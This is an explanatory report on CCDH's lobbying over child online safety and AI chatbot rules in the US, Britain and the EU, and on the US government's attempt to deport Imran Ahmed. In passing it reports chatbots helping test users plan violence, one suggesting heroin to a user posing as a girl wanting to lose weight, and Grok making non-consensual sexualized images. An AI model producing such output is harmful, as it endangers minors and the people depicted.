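The Senate version of KOSA would create a duty of care towards minors. It would also require platforms to give children safer default settings and families tools to manage recommendations, privacy and notifications. CCDH says in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026) that the bill would also expand transparency and support independent research. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general would enforce the bill.

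CCDH supports the bill, arguing that technology companies rarely take reasonable steps to prevent harm unless the law makes them. Its main example is financial sextortion, in which offenders persuade children to send intimate images and then demand money. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 50,000 reports of this in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Some of the rise could come from better reporting, but the figures fit the argument for a duty of care, since platforms decide whether a stranger can message a child.

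KOSA would do much less about chatbots. The bill as introduced in 2025 covers online platforms, video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. It defines an online platform as a service that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, a definition that fits X but not ChatGPT. A chatbot built into a social network might come under the network's duty of care. CCDH says that chatbots need "rules built for AI" because they remember conversations and simulate relationships.

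Critics say the duty of care would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech, especially material for LGBTQ+ teenagers. CCDH replies that the Senate bill is solely about how companies design and run their products and does not restrict what people can say. The distinction between design and speech is clear enough for a setting that stops strangers from messaging children, but less clear for recommendations, because whether a recommendation is harmful depends on what the post says. A platform worried about eating disorders could recommend all posts about food and weight less often, including advice on recovery. Courts have had trouble with the same distinction in lawsuits over addictive design, and Public Knowledge reports that judges have dismissed many of them because the complaints were really about content.

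Another objection is that the rules would burden adults. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt that the House's rival package, the KIDS Act, would push services to check everyone's age. The package's KOSA section says it does not require age verification, but Mullin expects companies facing several different age rules to check all users as the safest course. On the day of the Senate committee's vote, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in a post that proposals encouraging age verification could undermine privacy and constitutional rights (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Mullin was writing about a different bill from the one CCDH supports, but any law with special duties towards minors gives companies a reason to find out which users are minors. CCDH's two August statements do not respond to this objection.

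The House passed its package in June by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The Senate committee then unanimously approved its own version and sent it to the full Senate, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Lawmakers had not agreed on a compromise by 9 October, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described hopes for a deal after the midterm elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

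### The two chatbot bills

The Senate committee approved two chatbot bills alongside KOSA. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from using minors' data for targeted advertising, profiling or training chatbots. It would also limit how much a chatbot remembers about a child and restrict features that encourage prolonged use. The CHATBOT Act, whose lead sponsors are Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents limit chat time and turn off alerts. It would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts.

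The CHATBOT Act's rule on answers may be more important than its family accounts. In CCDH's November 2026 test, researchers had linked each child's ChatGPT account to a parent's, and many of the answers were still harmful. The act would also have the age-check problem, since a company can't ask for parental consent unless it knows a user is a teenager.

CCDH's main demand on AI, in its statement of 5 August, is safety testing before release, with the FTC setting minimum standards. It does not name a bill that would require this. Going by CCDH's summaries, neither of the two chatbot bills includes such testing.

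CCDH also misdescribed its evidence when arguing for these bills. In both August statements, it said the 53% figure from *Fake Friend* came from accounts posing as 13-year-olds, but it came from the separate API test.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would do the most to make AI companies pay for harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court if a defective one injured them. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, sets out the main rules:

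- Developers could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product.
- A deployer, meaning a business or person that operates the system, would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.
- A deployer could also have to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.
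- Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.
- Companies could not use their terms of service to make customers waive these rights.

The act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

By August 2026, CCDH had endorsed Durbin and Hawley's bill to let victims sue AI companies, though it was not among the 12 supporting organisations that the sponsors listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. CCDH says the act "creates incentives for companies to build safety into their products from the beginning", and compares AI to cars, toys and medicines, whose makers can already be sued. The bill would have courts enforce Safety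 by Design, without the new regulator that CCDH's framework calls for.

CCDH's tests could be useful in such lawsuits. Public Knowledge says the bill would require a developer to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. CCDH's finding that Claude usually refused to help plan violence would make it harder for a competitor to claim that no safer design existed. A family would still have to show that the defect caused their child's injury, and tests with invented users cannot show that.

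Public Knowledge doubts that the law is necessary. The families of Adam Raine, aged 16, and Sewell Seltzer III, aged 14, have already sued OpenAI and Character.AI under existing law over the boys' suicides, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Public Knowledge also worries that developers who release open-source models, and have little control over what others do with them, could face claims over uses they never foresaw. Small teams, which are less able than large companies to absorb the cost of a lawsuit, may decide not to publish their models. The rule on substantial modifications would shift some of the blame to whoever changed the model, but the original developer might still have to defend itself in court. CCDH does not address open-source developers separately, but argues that product liability can adapt to new technology.

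The bill also defines AI very broadly, as software that makes predictions or recommendations using statistical methods, which could include the algorithm that ranks a social media feed. A platform sued over its recommendations would probably invoke Section 230. Carson told the Senate that legislation from Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but the senators' summary of the AI LEAD Act lists no such provision. The bill was still waiting for a committee vote in late August.

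### Testimony and the lawsuits over Grok

In December 2021, Ahmed testified for CCDH at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on "Legislation to Build a Safer Internet". CCDH's *Testimony before the U.S. Congress* describes his subject as social media companies' failure to act on misinformation and hate. He argued that keeping users agitated and addicted was highly profitable. The hearing took place before CCDH had written STAR and almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

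By October 2026 he was testifying about AI before the New York City Council, alongside representatives of large technology companies. He supported AI safety measures and cited CCDH's finding that eight in ten chatbots helped plan violent attacks. CCDH's account of the hearing, as Newsroom America relayed it, does not identify a bill.

Without waiting for Congress, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images on 23 November 2026. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the new name of xAI. Oregon accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexualized images of people without their consent, including images of child sexual abuse (Duncan 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

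Both states are suing under their consumer protection laws. Virginia says the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and misled the public about the restrictions they introduced in January (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The state alleges that users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website, and that limiting the feature to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent". SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool.

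Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations, since a million of them would come to $2.5 billion. The state also wants the companies to give up any profits they made from the alleged violations.

CCDH says the attorneys general cited its research when they announced the lawsuits, and presents this as a sign that its work is leading to legal accountability. Rankin reports that both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets and does not mention CCDH.

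The lawsuits do not depend on any of the six bills. Because they concern the companies' own product and their own statements about it, they give the defendants less room to invoke Section 230. CCDH noted in its 2024 framework that US regulators can punish technology companies for breaking their promises, as when the FTC fined Meta $5 billion in 2019, but it questioned whether this was enough to deter them. A deception claim also requires a misleading statement, whereas a duty of care or a product liability law could reach a company that released an unsafe chatbot without ever promising that it was safe.

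## How has CCDH tried to shape British and European rules on AI?

CCDH was lobbying for Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) before ChatGPT existed, and most of its proposals on AI would extend those laws to chatbots. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for services that carry users' posts or search the web. A chatbot that writes its own answers in a private conversation doesn't fit easily into either category.

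### What CCDH wanted from the Online Safety Act

The British government published a draft bill in May 2021, and a committee of both Houses of Parliament took evidence on it. CCDH asked that the bill itself name misinformation as content harmful to adults, which platforms would have to "mitigate and manage". In 2022 Ahmed sent a longer submission to the Public Bill Committee, the MPs who examined the finished bill clause by clause. He repeated the request about misinformation and added others, most of which Parliament did not grant in full.

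| What CCDH asked for in 2022 | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Name misinformation as a harm to adults | Covers false information only where it is illegal or harmful to children |
| Let independent organisations obtain platforms' data | No right of access; Ofcom, the regulator, had to report on the subject |
| Let Ofcom audit platforms | Ofcom can carry out audits and commission expert reports |
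| Put stronger duties on small, high-risk sites | Duties on illegal content for services of every size; extra duties only above thresholds that ministers set |
| Let Ofcom oversee all online advertising | Duties on fraudulent advertising for the largest services |
| Let Ofcom require "proactive" moderation tools for lawful content | Ofcom can require such tools for illegal content and content harmful to children |

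Ahmed wrote that the government had adopted CCDH's earlier recommendation on audits. This is CCDH's own account, and regulators so often have audit powers that the government could have decided on this one without CCDH. CCDH clearly lost on misinformation. In November 2022 the government dropped the bill's duties on lawful content harmful to adults after critics, including some in the governing party, said the duties would lead to censorship.

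Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These duties are close to the duty of care in STAR. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

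Senior managers' liability is much narrower, and releasing a dangerous product is not in itself an offence. Prosecutors can charge a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to stop the company ignoring Ofcom's formal demands for information. They can also charge officers whose consent, connivance or neglect leads a company to defy certain orders on protecting children.

Ahmed told MPs what he thought was still missing on 21 January 2025, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The committee was investigating the riots of summer 2024, which followed false claims online about the identity of an attacker who had killed three girls in Southport. CCDH had held a meeting afterwards with government departments, Ofcom, counter-terrorism police and the advertising industry, and came away with five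 recommendations:

- Bring back risk assessments and reporting on misinformation.
- Give researchers better access to data, so that they can spot new harms.
- Create a procedure for Ofcom to respond to crises.
- Close the loophole for small, high-risk platforms, which Ahmed said the minister had refused to do.
- Deal with the advertising revenue that rewards harmful posts.

Ahmed also said the Act contained no transparency requirements. This was an overstatement, because the largest services must publish transparency reports to Ofcom's specification, but his complaint was fair about researchers' access to data. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create a right of access for researchers. They had not used it by May 2026, when CCDH told another committee that access had been "long promised and long delayed".

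### Why some chatbots fall outside the Act

The Online Safety Act regulates types of service and does not mention chatbots as a category. Ofcom set out how it reads the law in an open letter to companies in November 2024. To find out whether the Act covers a chatbot, one has to work through what people can do with it:

1. If users can come across material that other users created or shared there, it is a "user-to-user" service. AI-generated material counts in the same way as anything else a user posts, and so do chatbots that users build for one another.
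2. If it searches more than one website or database, it is a search service.
3. If it generates pornography, its provider must check that users are adults.
4. If it does none of these things, the Act's safety duties do not apply, however dangerous its answers are.

| Example | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Grok posting images publicly on X | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service |
| An app where users publish AI characters for others to talk to | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
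| ChatGPT searching the web | Yes, as a search service, though its answers written without a search are a harder case |
| A companion app with one company-made character, private chats and no web search | No |

The companion app illustrates CCDH's objection. A forum would have duties under the Act if a stranger there explained to a child how to hide self-harm, but the app's maker would have none if the app's character gave the same explanation, even though the maker had built the system that wrote it.

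In January 2025 Ahmed named AI as one of three subjects for what CCDH called "Project Online Safety Act 2.0", alongside algorithms and advertising. He was mostly worried about disinformation. He argued that social media had already made it almost free to distribute a false message, and that generative AI now made it almost free to write one. A propagandist could generate 1,000 versions, post them, see which attracted the most attention and use the results to write better ones. Ahmed wanted companies to disclose what material they put into their models and the safeguards they applied to the output. He also cited CCDH's tests on eating disorders, in which one chatbot suggested heroin to a user posing as a girl who wanted to lose weight. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise inadequate safeguards, but would not by itself oblige companies to improve them.

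The committee's report, published in July 2025, recommended legislation to bring generative AI platforms into line with other high-risk online services. The government declined, saying the Act already regulated AI-generated content. The Act did cover such content when users shared it, but the government didn't answer the question about private chats. In February 2026, after the outcry over Grok's images, the government changed its position and promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content.

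Hanno Fenech, CCDH's UK policy manager, told MPs on the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee on 19 May that CCDH had worked with Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, on an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill (*Modernising Elections*, 2026). The amendment would have required risk assessments for chatbots. Fenech did not tell the MPs what had happened to it. Another witness pointed out that the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, contained no AI legislation.

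The two approaches differ greatly for the harms CCDH tests. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in Britain, so a duty limited to illegal content could cover a chatbot that did so. A starvation diet for a 13-year-old is usually lawful, so a company could comply with that duty while its chatbot kept writing such diets. Only a duty to assess and reduce risks to children would cover both. Until ministers bring a wider duty into force, the Act covers only chatbots that fall within its 2023 definitions.

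### CCDH's evidence on elections

At the May 2026 hearing on elections, Fenech argued that AI tools had become so easy to use that the law had to put responsibility on the companies that develop them. He said that prosecuting individuals was difficult, partly because platforms had refused police requests to identify people who made deepfakes. He supported personal liability for senior managers and compared it to the rules for banks after the financial crisis, which he said seemed to have made a difference.

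CCDH had also helped write a model code of practice for elections, published in February 2026 with partners in the Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows the Act's implementation. Under the code, platforms would assess election risks under Ofcom's supervision, and candidates who reported abuse would get a result. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told the same hearing that the Public Bill Office, which decides whether amendments are in order, had rejected an amendment to put the code into law.

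Fenech's main evidence was a CCDH analysis of about 8 million comments directed at politicians. Using an AI classifier, CCDH found three times as many abusive comments in the six months after Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025 as in the six months before. The increase fits CCDH's explanation, but comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in what politicians were arguing about.

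Evidence on AI itself was thinner. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the MPs that researchers had found only 16 cases of deepfakes and other AI disinformation going viral in the 2024 general election campaign. In the 2026 local elections, the Electoral Commission examined 900,000 posts and found 10 of concern. Stockwell thought the rare cases could still do serious harm, especially pornographic deepfakes of female MPs. His figures support rules aimed at those cases better than they support Ahmed's description of a "thermonuclear age of disinformation".

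### Four proposals for the Digital Services Act

CCDH put its European proposals to child-safety specialists on 21 May 2026. According to the notes published by Better Internet for Kids, it asked the EU to:

- require thorough risk assessments, and measures to reduce the risks, for generative AI built into very large platforms and search engines;
- clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots;
- designate large standalone chatbots as very large online search engines (VLOSEs), because people use them that way;
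- add chatbots as a category of their own when the EU reviews the DSA in 2027.

The DSA already does much of what CCDH wants for built-in AI. It requires the largest services to assess risks from their design and related systems, and to do so before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A social network that adds a chatbot would have trouble arguing that this duty did not apply. CCDH's request would make the duty explicit. The duty is the closest thing in European law to the testing before release that Safety by Design calls for.

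The EU would probably find it harder to "clarify" that the DSA covers every chatbot. The DSA regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store information that their users provide, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. CCDH's request for a new category in 2027 also suggests that clarification may not be enough, since there would be less need for one if the law already covered all chatbots.

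Treating chatbots as search engines is a workable stopgap, but search is only part of what they do. CCDH told the meeting that children also use them as study aids and for emotional support. The DSA's article on protecting minors applies to online platforms but not to search engines, so a very large online search engine's duties towards children come mainly from its risk assessments.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

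The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026. CCDH had asked for this three months earlier, but there is no official evidence that its request influenced the decision. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* attributes the decision to user numbers and does not mention CCDH. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The idea was also older than CCDH's briefing. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had examined ways of designating ChatGPT three years before.

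OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Its main obligations are to:

- assess how ChatGPT could contribute to systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, fundamental rights and elections;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- pay for independent audits and publish transparency reports;
- keep a public library of the advertisements it shows;
- give approved researchers data for studying the risks and OpenAI's measures against them.

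The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. Together, the rules match STAR more closely than anything CCDH has obtained for chatbots in Britain or from the US Congress.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT they cover. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as one of the search engine's "related systems", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. This matters for CCDH's concerns because, if the Commission counted only the search function, the assessment would cover a diet plan that ChatGPT found online but might not cover one it composed from its training.

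Researchers also stand to gain from the designation. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, already uses the same procedure to study Google's AI summaries. Organisations without approval have a right only to publicly accessible data, which on a social network includes millions of posts. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so a group like CCDH would probably need approval to learn much more than it can by questioning the chatbot.

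### The civil-liberties objection

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, has argued since before the Online Safety Act passed that the Act will lead companies to remove lawful posts. The Act makes companies treat a post as illegal when they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, which requires much weaker evidence than a court would need to convict the person who wrote it.

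The objection changes somewhat when applied to chatbots. A refusal can deprive a user of lawful and useful information, such as how to reduce the danger of a drug they have already taken, although it does not delete anybody's post. Users also lose privacy if a company has to monitor intimate conversations for signs of a crisis. Some of CCDH's allies are cautious too. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who appeared beside Fenech and wants AI legislation, told MPs that acting against AI-generated misinformation carried "huge risks to free speech".

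In January 2025, Ahmed said that criminalising speech would be "bananas". He said people had a right to be wrong and even to lie, and criticised a Brazilian law for letting the state remove individual posts. He wanted platforms to be open about how their systems work, and to face consequences when they negligently or knowingly promoted harmful falsehoods. The distinction between punishing speech and holding companies responsible for what they promote is easier to maintain for a chatbot, whose maker controls what it writes, than for a forum.

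CCDH's record on lawful speech is less consistent than this answer implies. In 2022 it wanted Ofcom to be able to require proactive moderation tools for lawful content, and wanted misinformation treated as a harm that platforms had to manage. Neither proposal would have sent anyone to prison for a post, but civil-liberties groups objected because both would have had a regulator pressing companies to limit what adults could lawfully say.

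### The US government's case against Ahmed

The Trump administration made a much harsher version of the censorship argument and directed it at Ahmed personally. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced sanctions against him and four other Europeans. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Feds From Detaining Hate Speech Researcher* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, cited CCDH's support for the Online Safety Act and the DSA, and its campaign to have platforms remove twelve prominent vaccine opponents. She also cited leaked CCDH documents that listed "kill Musk's Twitter" as a priority.

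Ahmed is a British citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, where he lives with his American wife and child. A permanent resident doesn't need a visa to stay, so the entry ban could not force him to leave. The greater threat was a provision of immigration law that allows deportation on foreign policy grounds. Ahmed sued, and on 25 December Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*.

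Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the lawsuit on 8 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, not because she accepted the government's argument. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, report that she thought Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" under the Constitution, but concluded that a recent appeal ruling prevented her from hearing them. That ruling may have been the one about Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist and permanent resident. Sundaram (2026), in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*, reports that in July the federal appeals court for New York held that Mahdawi's challenge to his detention belonged in immigration court.

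Also in July, another federal judge had blocked the policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech or denying them visas. Preska nevertheless kept Ahmed's protection in place for only five more business days, until 15 September, to give him time to appeal. On 10 September, CCDH said it had formally asked her to extend the protection.

CCDH replied to the dismissal in *We will not be silenced* (2026). Ahmed said that the government was punishing him for research and advocacy that the First Amendment protects, and that "transparency and accountability are not censorship". CCDH also quoted Preska's order, in which she remarked that Rubio had, "without a hint of irony", sought to protect freedom of expression by declaring a man deportable for his advocacy.

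The government is right that CCDH has lobbied foreign legislatures for laws that bind American companies, and that some of its proposals would have restricted lawful speech. But CCDH cannot remove posts or fine companies. Parliament and the EU's institutions passed the laws, and the American companies subject to them also lobbied on them. Objections to those laws are a reason to argue with Britain and the EU, but they do not explain why a resident who argued for the laws should lose his home in Washington.
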